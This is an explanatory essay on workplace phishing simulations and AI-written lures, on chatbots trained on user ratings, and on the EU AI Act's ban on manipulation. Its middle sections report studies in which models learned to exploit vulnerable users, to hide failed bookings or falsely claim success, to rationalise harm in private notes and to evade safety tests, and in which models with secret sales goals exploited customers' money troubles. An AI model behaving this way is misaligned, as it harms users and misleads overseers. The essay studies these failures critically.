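In September 2020, the newspaper company Tribune Publishing emailed staff a false offer of bonuses, supposedly the result of its cost-cutting. In a joint letter on the website of NewsGuild (2020), nine staff unions called the email "utterly heartless". They asked for a full apology and for staff who had clicked to be excused from training. Tribune had used KnowBe4's software. Sjouwerman (2020), writing for KnowBe4 in *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email*, said Tribune had created the test itself, though KnowBe4 had an interest in saying so. If that is true, a supplier can't prevent such messages by offering only harmless lures, because customers can write their own.

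On December 14 of that year, the web company GoDaddy sent employees a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in a form. Roughly 500 people failed, according to The Copper Courier. They got extra training instead of the money, according to SHRM, an association for personnel managers.

On April 21, 2021, the British rail company West Midlands Trains thanked its staff for their work during the pandemic and falsely promised them a one-off payment as part of a cyber security exercise. *Rail staff falsely promised bonus in cyber security exercise* (Webber, 2021) puts the number of recipients at 2,500, while *Cynical and shocking* (Gahir, 2021) puts it at more than 400. The rail union TSSA said one of the company's workers had died of Covid-19.

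On August 18, 2024, UC Santa Cruz's IT department sent people at the university a simulated phishing email that used fear instead of money, saying that someone on campus had Ebola. The university's health centre told them the same day, in *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), that there were no cases.

On June 16, 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, a Canadian health authority, sent thousands of nurses, doctors and other workers a simulated phishing email offering an extra paid day off. It presented the day off as thanks for their work during a software change, according to the union NAPE (2026). Anyone who clicked the button to claim the day failed the test, according to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test*. CUPE NL, another union, said the employer had kept refusing requests for leave, knew staff were desperate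 for time off and "chose to exploit that feeling". The authority apologised, but it was still reviewing the exercise in September, according to Fagan's (2026) *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing Exercise*.

At the end of September, the owner of the New York Knicks tested some of its office staff with a phishing email that offered them a personalised ring to celebrate the basketball team's championship. Those who clicked had to attend a security class, according to ABC News' *Knicks ownership says it used employee championship rings email as phishing bait* (2026), which cites an earlier report in The Athletic.

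### Does it matter that criminals use the same lures?

Most of these operators defended their tests by saying they resembled real attacks. GoDaddy said its test "mimicked real attempts in play today", according to NDTV. The Journal reported that West Midlands Trains told staff it had copied tactics criminals use every day. Hughey (2024) wrote in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that UC Santa Cruz's security team had modelled the Ebola exercise on a real incident. The Knicks' owner said hackers had recently extorted the company after stealing an employee's password in "a similar phishing attack".

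Phishing is a real threat. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a university with about 9,000 workers whose filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed another 934. One attack there compromised only seven accounts but took more than 2,000 hours of work to deal with.

But an exercise can imitate real attacks without using a cruel lure. In one attack on UC Santa Cruz, described in the university's *Security Alert*, criminals used hijacked university accounts to send emails with official-sounding subject lines and links to fake login pages. An exercise could copy all of that with a dull notice about file storage. The Knicks' owner didn't say what its attackers had promised, so "similar" may mean only that they also asked for a password.

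An employer can also warn staff that criminals promise bonuses, and include an example of such a message. In the trial at the Dutch ministry, information alone protected staff about as well as a simulated attack.

The two lies also affect the victim differently. Someone who falls for a criminal's bonus offer can blame the criminal and turn to the employer for help. If the employer sent the offer, the same person learns that a message of thanks from management may be a trick. WFTV's *Knicks championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026) quotes a later statement in which the Knicks' owner defended the exercise but called the choice of the ring a mistake, which is a sensible position.

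### What staff lose, and how well anyone has measured it

The unions' statements are good evidence that some people were angry, but they don't show how many. CP24's *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (2026) reports that union leaders in Newfoundland said the false holiday might push some health workers to leave early. The leaders made that prediction within days of the test, and confirming it would take a count of resignations.

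Ryan Wright, a professor of IT at the University of Virginia, told SHRM that a large field experiment had shown that phishing tests can lead people to see cybersecurity as "an agent of harm" and to feel betrayed. This is better evidence than complaints in the press because an experiment can show that the tests cause such feelings. In his summary, Wright didn't say how common or lasting the feelings were, so an employer can't tell from it how much harm to expect.

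Ahmed, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Training via AI*, surveyed 192 employees, who found their current training informative but not very engaging or effective. Some employees in the first ETH trial felt that their company was protecting them, though that may have been a false sense of security rather than approval. Neither survey asked about lures that promise false bonuses, so these results don't show that staff approve of them.

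It is less clear whether failing a test damages people's confidence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, considers confidence crucial and advises employers to give staff feedback when they report a message. The advice is reasonable, since someone who hears only about their failures could conclude that reporting is pointless. But an employee who overestimates their skill at spotting phishing might benefit from losing some confidence.

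The time staff spend is easier to estimate. If each of the 9,000 workers at Bethany and colleagues' university spent two minutes a month on test messages, together they would spend 3,600 hours a year. To save that much time, the tests would have to prevent about two attacks a year like the one on the seven accounts. That is plausible if the tests work well, but the small effects in the large trials make it doubtful.

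People may also start to ignore genuine messages. The Knicks' owner was giving real rings and jewelry to employees and others, so a worker who had learned from the test might have deleted a genuine offer. A false Ebola warning could be more serious if it made people slower to believe the next health alert. Missed messages could be the greatest harm from such tests, but the big trials didn't measure them.

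### How a system fits a lure to one person

Many simulated phishing campaigns send the same few lures to everyone. A system that writes a separate lure for each person can use information about their job, such as their role, colleagues and current projects, as well as the record of their weaknesses.

To learn from that record, the system can label each message by its cues, such as urgency, a manager's authority or the prospect of money. After each response, it adjusts its estimate of how strongly each cue in the message affects that person. If Nora clicks on an urgent invoice and an urgent parcel notice but ignores non-urgent versions of both, the system will infer that urgency affects her more than the topic does. Hydari and colleagues' data suggest that people have such patterns, but a system would learn little about any one person from twelve tests a year.

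*Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) combines questionnaires with reaction times to sort people into groups. People who scored higher for agreeableness and respect for authority were less likely to fall for phishing. A designer who chose lures by personality, assuming that obedient employees fall for messages from the boss, would have targeted the wrong people in that sample. The opposite assumption isn't safe either, because the study measured everyone only once and relied partly on their descriptions of themselves.

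Language models make the messages easy to write. Bethany and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to workers at their university and found that those written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The AI's emails did significantly better when they referred to current events at the university. Among the 34 people who typed in their details and answered a questionnaire, the main reasons for doing so were the apparent sender, the relevance of the message and its urgency.

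### Which personal details make a lure convincing

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much personal detail matters in phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had the language model GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of them, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers were told that all the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

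| What the model knew | Average rating, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's first name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most personal emails, at the fourth level, clearly raised the number of people who said they would open the link. The odds were 2.29 times those at the first level (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43), while the differences at the two middle levels could be due to chance. People said they would report the email in about 25% of answers at the first level, but only 16% at the fourth. An IT department that relies on reports would therefore hear less about the attacks that fool the most people.

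Personal details could also make an email less convincing. One participant's email mentioned lesson plans, which that person never writes, and another's supposedly came from an events team that didn't exist. In 109 of 329 comments about personal details, participants described the details as a reason for suspicion, usually because they were wrong or vague. People were also suspicious of emailed requests that colleagues would normally make by phone or chat. By contrast, in 72 of 95 comments about gifts, favours and other rewards, participants said these made a message more convincing, which helps explain why employers keep choosing bonuses as lures.

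These figures don't predict how many people would click at work, because the participants knew every message was fake, saw no genuine ones for comparison, and had just answered questions about phishing. The comparison between levels is more reliable, since everyone rated emails from all four under the same conditions.

An employer's system would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, because it could check the staff directory and see how each team communicates. Its lures could be harder to spot than most criminals', which weakens the argument that the tests only copy real attacks. An employer could answer that a criminal who has hijacked a colleague's account also knows these things. That justifies some tests with inside information, but an employer that wants to know how staff handle a stranger's email should give the language model only what a stranger could find out.

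### A different test for everyone

Personalised lures also make the results harder to interpret. An employer can measure how hard a shared lure is to spot by sending it to a random group first, but it can't do this with a lure that suits only one person. The lures also improve as the system learns more about that person. An employee could click more often in December than in January even though she had become better at spotting fakes, and her manager would see only the rising click rate.

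One remedy is to judge progress only by a few identical lures sent to everyone during the year, and to use the personalised messages just for practice. NIST's Phish Scale could help compare the personalised messages, but someone would have to rate the same message separately for each person or job, because people's usual mail differs.

When AI writes thousands of different lures, nobody can read them all before they go out. A manager approving ten lures may notice that one promises a bonus to people whose pay is frozen. A language model told to write something relevant to a particular employee could mention her rent, if it had that information, without anyone at the company checking the email first. Rewarding the system for clicks could make such messages more likely.

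### Does training fitted to the person work better?

The best argument for personal targeting is that it could give people the lessons they need. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, which introduced the inbox-scanning system CyberGLA, includes a small test of it. The researchers randomly divided 51 students into three groups. One spent 30 minutes with CyberGLA, another used a commercial course, and the third had no training. On a 25-question quiz immediately afterwards, the CyberGLA group scored 93 out of 100, the commercial course group 85, and the untrained group 82.

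CyberGLA beat the commercial course by two questions, possibly because its lessons were interactive. The paper describes an improvement of 20–25%, which is more than these scores support. CyberGLA also doesn't choose lessons based on each person's mistakes, so we can't infer much from this result about a system that keeps a record of each person's weaknesses.

Francia and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *It's a Match* by Schöni and others, in which matching phishing training to people's proficiency improved results. Proficiency is closer to what a weakness record contains, but it is a general level of skill. Cranford and colleagues' comparison used individual histories, but only with simulated employees. None of this work shows that people handle real emails at work better when their lessons are based on their own errors than when everyone gets the same lesson.

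An employer with a few thousand staff could test whether tailoring lessons to each person helps. It could give half of them lessons based on their own errors and the other half lessons based on a randomly chosen colleague's errors, then send everyone the same new lures some months later. If the two groups did equally well, the employer would not need to keep detailed records on individuals for training.

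### Consent before the test and an explanation afterwards

Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* that informed consent to research usually requires participants to have full information, understand it, agree voluntarily and be able to withdraw at any time. A general notice that phishing tests take place gives staff some of the information, but no chance to agree or withdraw. Asking them to consent to each deception would give them that chance, but it would ruin the test.

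Researchers who need to deceive people can ask an ethics panel to waive consent. In the United States, a panel can do this if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the study wouldn't be practicable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers also have to explain the deception afterwards. A fake parking notice could probably meet these conditions, but a false report of an Ebola case would be less likely to. An employer that sends the same email purely as training usually doesn't need a panel's permission, even though the effect on the recipient is the same.

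Francia and colleagues avoided the problem by deceiving nobody, and still learned which details people find convincing. An employer could use their method for the most sensitive lures. In a training session, Nora could discuss why an openly fake wage offer is tempting, without first believing in it for an hour. This wouldn't train her to notice such a message on a busy morning, but she could practise that on fake invoices.

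When an employer does deceive people, it should explain the test to everyone who got the message. At UC Santa Cruz, only people who click see the page headed *OOPS! You Clicked on a Simulated Phishing Email!*, which tells them that the email was a test and what a real attack could have done. Without the health centre's correction, someone who believed the Ebola warning but didn't click would have stayed frightened. A nurse who read about the extra day off and put off claiming it until the weekend might already have made plans. A prompt message to all recipients would correct the false belief, and the University of South Florida experiments suggest that it would also teach more.

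A small review panel within the company could stop the worst lures before they are sent. It should include someone who doesn't work in security and someone who can speak for the staff. The panel could ban the topics that caused disputes in past exercises, including pay, bonuses, leave and medical emergencies, and might add redundancies and deaths. For AI-written lures, it could use a second program to block messages on these topics, then read a random sample of the rest, because the program could miss a message that exploits someone's debts without using the word "money".

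Difficulty ratings don't replace such a list, because a false bonus can get the same rating on the Phish Scale as a false change to the parking rules. But a panel can use the ratings to ask for a harmless lure of the same difficulty. A test can be hard without being cruel. The San Diego notice about vacation policy, for example, worked well without promising anyone anything.

### After the test: scores, managers and thieves

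Clicking a simulated phishing lure can affect an employee long after the test ends. The system may add the click to a risk score, assign the employee a course or show the click to a manager. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations not to punish people who fall for phishing, because staff who fear reprisals are less likely to report their mistakes promptly. Hiding a mistake can do far more harm than the click itself, since the IT department can't shut out an attacker it doesn't know about.

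Punishing people for clicking would also be unfair to many of them. Suppose an employee gets one fake email a month and has a 10% chance of clicking on each, roughly the typical rate in San Diego. A rule that disciplined people for a second click within a year would punish 34% of such employees, and 12% of those half as likely to click. If the system also wrote harder lures for some people than for others, the rule would be even less fair.

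Managers rarely need individual results to run a training programme. A manager who learns that a quarter of the accounts team fell for fake invoices can change how invoices arrive without knowing who clicked. The trainer needs the names to choose each person's next lesson, but doesn't have to share them with the manager. Privacy also affects whether staff will accept the training. Employees in Ahmed and colleagues' survey were strongly interested in AI-based training, but privacy concerns made them hesitant.

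A real attacker would find the record more useful than any manager would, and could plausibly steal it. In *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students*, UC Santa Cruz reported that attackers had taken over more than 300 email accounts. If a security team emails managers a monthly list of people who clicked, anyone who hijacks one manager's account can read it.

The safest thing to do with individual results is to delete them. Francia and colleagues removed names and workplaces from the data they planned to publish and scheduled the originals for deletion three years after data collection ended. An employer needs individual results for less time than that. It could delete them once the person has finished the relevant lesson and a later test, and keep only totals for each department. The system would then have less information about Nora when choosing her next message, but that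 loss is small as long as nobody has shown that the extra detail improves the training.

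## Chatbots trained on user approval that learned whom they could exploit

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to look for their weak points without anyone having decided that it should, whereas an employer that runs phishing tests has at least decided to look for its employees' weak points. This can happen because ratings show which replies users liked, and some users like replies that harm them.

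### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to answer well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of this training. The model writes replies, and the developer scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, then updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Paid raters can judge how likeable a reply is, and so can users, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. User ratings are free and plentiful, and a company that needs its users to come back has a commercial reason to please them.

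A user usually rates a reply soon after reading it, before finding out whether the advice was any good. The user also can't see everything the chatbot did, such as whether a booking went through. And people enjoy being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

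They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and thought its replies were better, by about 9% in an earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one of the experiments, according to Fortune (2026), people rated flattering and unflattering replies as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery. Ratings can also be sabotaged. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's ratings can change what a model tells everyone.

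### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when ratings are the only reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the users and their problems. Another copy of Llama, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

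In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the model more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

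| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting an urge to gamble, drink or steal | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking tickets | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
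| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In this first experiment, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth to being told to go ahead, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means. Each conversation began with notes, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

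Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with almost all the others.

Williams and colleagues tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of an invented patient, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who could barely stay awake at work. Only the character traits in his notes differed. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, it praised him for three days without the drug and looked for other ways to cope.

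### Why it pays to target two people in a hundred

Suppose 100 people ask a wellbeing assistant whether they may give in to an urge, and two of them are gameable. Those two rate an indulgent reply 9 and an honest reply 5. The other 98 rate the indulgent reply 2 and the honest reply 8.

| The assistant's behaviour | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 5 | 7.94 |
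| Indulgent with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Indulgent with the two, honest with the rest | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Selective indulgence scores highest because it loses no points with the 98 users who aren't gameable and gains four points for each user who is. That gain per user is the same however few gameable users there are, so being rare doesn't protect them.

Being hard to recognise could protect gameable users. If the assistant estimates a probability *q* that a user is gameable, indulgence scores 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average, and honesty scores 5*q* + 8(1 − *q*). Indulgence scores higher only when *q* is above 0.6. With 2% of users gameable, a cue has to be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise *q* that far. The notes in the experiment supplied such a cue, because they described every gameable user, and nobody else, as gullible or dependent.

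Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious cues. Half the users in these tests were gameable, so in my example's terms a cue only 1.5 times as common among them would be enough. In one version the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to indulge people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people, perhaps because its safety training had made it careful with gullible people. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model had to judge people by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

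The colour result shows that a model can pick out exploitable users by any detail that correlates with generous ratings, even if that detail isn't a weakness. Nobody has shown that a model could find such faint cues when only 2% of users are gameable, though a commercial chatbot that retains months of conversation would have far more details to use.

### Two remedies and their side effects

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

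They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot was trained on them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let this through, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the failed booking and listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Users would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but they may never suspect that the model talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

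The filter recognised most of the harmful replies about therapy and politics, and the conversations it left in were mostly borderline. The model still became harmful, probably because the most indulgent of the borderline replies got the best ratings, so each round of training pushed it a little further towards indulgence.

### Why the usual tests found nothing

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, using two tests, and for toxic language using one. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored the same as before, and when only 2% of users were gameable, any difference disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the harm in therapy remained, so a developer looking at the scores could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

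The tests did not cover the relevant situations. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and none includes a dependent patient asking for permission to gamble. Even if one had, averaging would have hidden the problem. In the example above, the assistant's average rating rises from 7.94 to 8.02 as it starts to exploit two people, so a developer watching that figure would see a small improvement.

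A better test sends the same message twice, changing one detail of the user's profile, and compares the replies. But a test that varied only gullibility would miss a model that had learned to look for some other trait, such as liking red. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those the model trained on, but outsiders usually can't do this.

Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write private notes before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that the drug was the only way he could keep his job, and that agreeing with him would keep him coming back to therapy. Such notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, but anyone checking them for ill will would mostly find concern for the user.

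### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment used only simulated users. Training a chatbot to exploit real addicts would be hard to justify, so a direct test on people is unlikely. In the simulation, the booking tool always failed and users who took a risky step always enjoyed it, which made harmful behaviour more rewarding than it would usually be. Llama-3-8B is also small and old by today's standards. But models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many, became harmful in the same way, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeting, but not how often commercial training does.

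A less extreme version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

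The update had passed OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and people who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the measured results. People noticed the flattery within days because it affected so many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. A model that misbehaved with only 2% of them would have affected 10 million people, while everyone else, including most of the testers, would have seen nothing wrong.

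### What current models do to people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which Claude might have distorted people's beliefs, or taken over their moral judgments and personal decisions, got more thumbs-up than average. This is the pattern Williams and colleagues had simulated, although people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical.

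Developers often train a separate model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues used one such model to select the best of up to 32 replies to prompts written to invite this kind of behaviour. Selecting replies this way made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common, so the model didn't favour such replies as strongly as users do, but it didn't counteract users' preference for them either.

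The largest experiment on live manipulation comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read one-sided information cards. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

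In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained such a tactic when it had those instructions, and 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The number of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor measure of a chatbot's influence. The chatbot was also more effective than the cards on investments, but the results on supplements were mixed. Some of its influence may have come from good arguments, which the experiment couldn't separate from manipulation.

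*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a weakness that a customer has mentioned. The study gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a secret sales goal. In one case, a customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the sales goal, but with the goal it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

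Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. Giving Gemini 3.6 Flash a secret goal raised the share of its replies that exploited the customer's finances, and the increase was 21.6 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so a developer can build a model that mostly resists such instructions. The customers were scripted and an operator supplied the goal, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned whom to target from ratings alone.

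Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect the exploitative replies automatically. General-purpose models used as judges averaged 62% accuracy at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, or 83% if they also read the customer's message. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on. A general-purpose filter like the one Williams and colleagues used would probably miss many such replies today.

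### What to reward in a coach or a wellbeing assistant

Daniel, a hypothetical user, wants to drink less and has signed up for a coaching app. On Friday evening he asks whether one night off would really matter. The developer could score the app's reply by Daniel's rating that night, his opinion a month later, or how much he is drinking three months later.

The rating on Friday is the easiest of these to collect, and the worst. If the app tells Daniel he has earned a drink, he will probably feel helped, and an assistant rewarded for that feeling will learn which users want permission to drink. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and others in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Ratings are more useful for detecting problems, since OpenAI notes that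 a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can investigate complaints without rewarding the model for praise.

Asking Daniel later gives him time to see what the advice led to. In *RLHS* (2025), users were less satisfied at the time with a model trained on hindsight ratings than with one trained on immediate ratings, but it served their interests better and they had fewer regrets. But people can only regret what they recognise as a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but more when they had come to believe something false. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that an assistant that learns each user's preferences could also gradually change them. A longer delay gives it more time to do so. People who have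 stopped using the app, perhaps because it failed them, are also unlikely to answer.

Measured improvement comes closest to what Daniel signed up for, if he chooses the measure himself. But people tend to seek help when things are at their worst, and many would improve anyway, so the developer needs a comparison group. Small benefits are also hard to detect. A trial comparing two versions of the app needs about 1,570 people using each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. There may be little benefit, as two randomised trials that Sharma and colleagues cite found no clear lasting gain in wellbeing from regular conversations with AI.

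This reward can go wrong too. If Daniel reports his own drinking, an app that made him ashamed could lead him to report fewer drinks without drinking any less. The app might also focus on people who are easy to help and neglect the rest, much as the phishing scheduler sent its tests to employees who were already good at spotting them. The developer would need to check the average result and also the results for heavy drinkers and for people who quit the app.

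Improvement over three months can't show which of several hundred replies helped Daniel, so it is better for choosing between versions of the app than for scoring single messages. Scoring Friday's reply still requires a standard that doesn't depend on whether Daniel liked it, such as an addiction counsellor's judgment or the written rules that some developers now train their models to follow.

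## Rules against manipulation: the EU's ban and AI developers' own policies

A company that sells Daniel's coaching app in Europe has to obey the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation, in point (a), and the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, in point (b). A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the app runs on another company's language model, the model's developer has probably also trained it to follow the developer's own rules.

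### What the ban on manipulation covers

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the official reading of Article 5, although they don't bind the courts. They divide point (a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
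3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm.

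Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the Commission interprets them as techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit a bias, a psychological vulnerability or the situation someone is in. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors persuasive messages to an individual's personal data, as a phishing system with a record of its target's weaknesses does.

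Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. EU lawmakers didn't limit their ban to hidden techniques, so it also covers those that people notice but can't resist.

The EU's ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, but lawmakers later added systems that have this effect without being intended to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Under *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the company doesn't need to have intended significant harm.

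The European Commission says the ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate by themselves. It says they may learn this from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, or from human feedback, if manipulation earns better ratings. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to manipulate from human feedback. If the manipulation is only incidental, the system falls outside the ban as long as its provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

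The Commission distinguishes a system's objective from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. The objective can be implicit in how the system works. An authority could therefore find that Nora's phishing system, which is rewarded for clicks, has the objective of getting her to click, even if her employer describes it as protection for staff.

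Authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. That test could miss a message written to exploit one person's worries, because the average member might see through it. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider the effect on the specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't. The harm need not have happened yet, but authorities should consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a company isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of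 events in their private life that it couldn't know about.

### One phishing exercise under the four conditions

Suppose Nora works in the EU. Her employer's system finds, in a record of her weaknesses, that she responds to offers of money, and a language model writes her a false wage offer.

| Condition | Does the wage offer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Yes, though a mailing list with fixed rules might not count as AI |
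| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, because the offer is false and the system chose it to fit her need for money |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably, because she clicks on a link she would have ignored if she had known the truth |
| Significant harm | Usually not, because an hour of false hope is unpleasant but short |

The European Commission discusses almost exactly this case in paragraph 134 of its guidelines. It accepts that security training that imitates phishing may use manipulative techniques, exploit people's cognitive biases without their awareness and distort their behaviour. It still places such training outside the ban because the distortion is temporary, serves "beneficial training and awareness raising purposes" and causes no significant harm.

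The training doesn't have to work, despite the word "beneficial". Article 5 doesn't require a system to benefit anyone, and the Commission gives this example under a heading about systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. An exercise that teaches nothing, like several in the large trials, can therefore be lawful as long as it does little damage. An employer can cite paragraph 134 to show that its exercise is probably legal, but not that it is worth doing.

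Evidence of benefit could still matter in a borderline case. The Commission excuses a stop-smoking chatbot partly because the long-term benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. An employer whose own figures showed no improvement would have no benefit to weigh against the distress it caused.

Some exercises could cause significant harm. If Nora believed the wage offer and promised her landlord money, she might lose her flat when the money didn't come. If her employer dismissed people for repeated clicks, the lure could lead to her losing her income in a few foreseeable steps. The employer could reply that its disciplinary policy caused the dismissal, not the message, but that reply is weak if it both wrote the policy and chose the lure. The Commission also says that short-term, reversible effects may count for more when they occur often.

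Paragraph 134 gives employers no guarantee, because it is an example in a non-binding document and the Commission calls its examples merely indicative. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, which makes it less likely that anyone would apply them to an ordinary test email.

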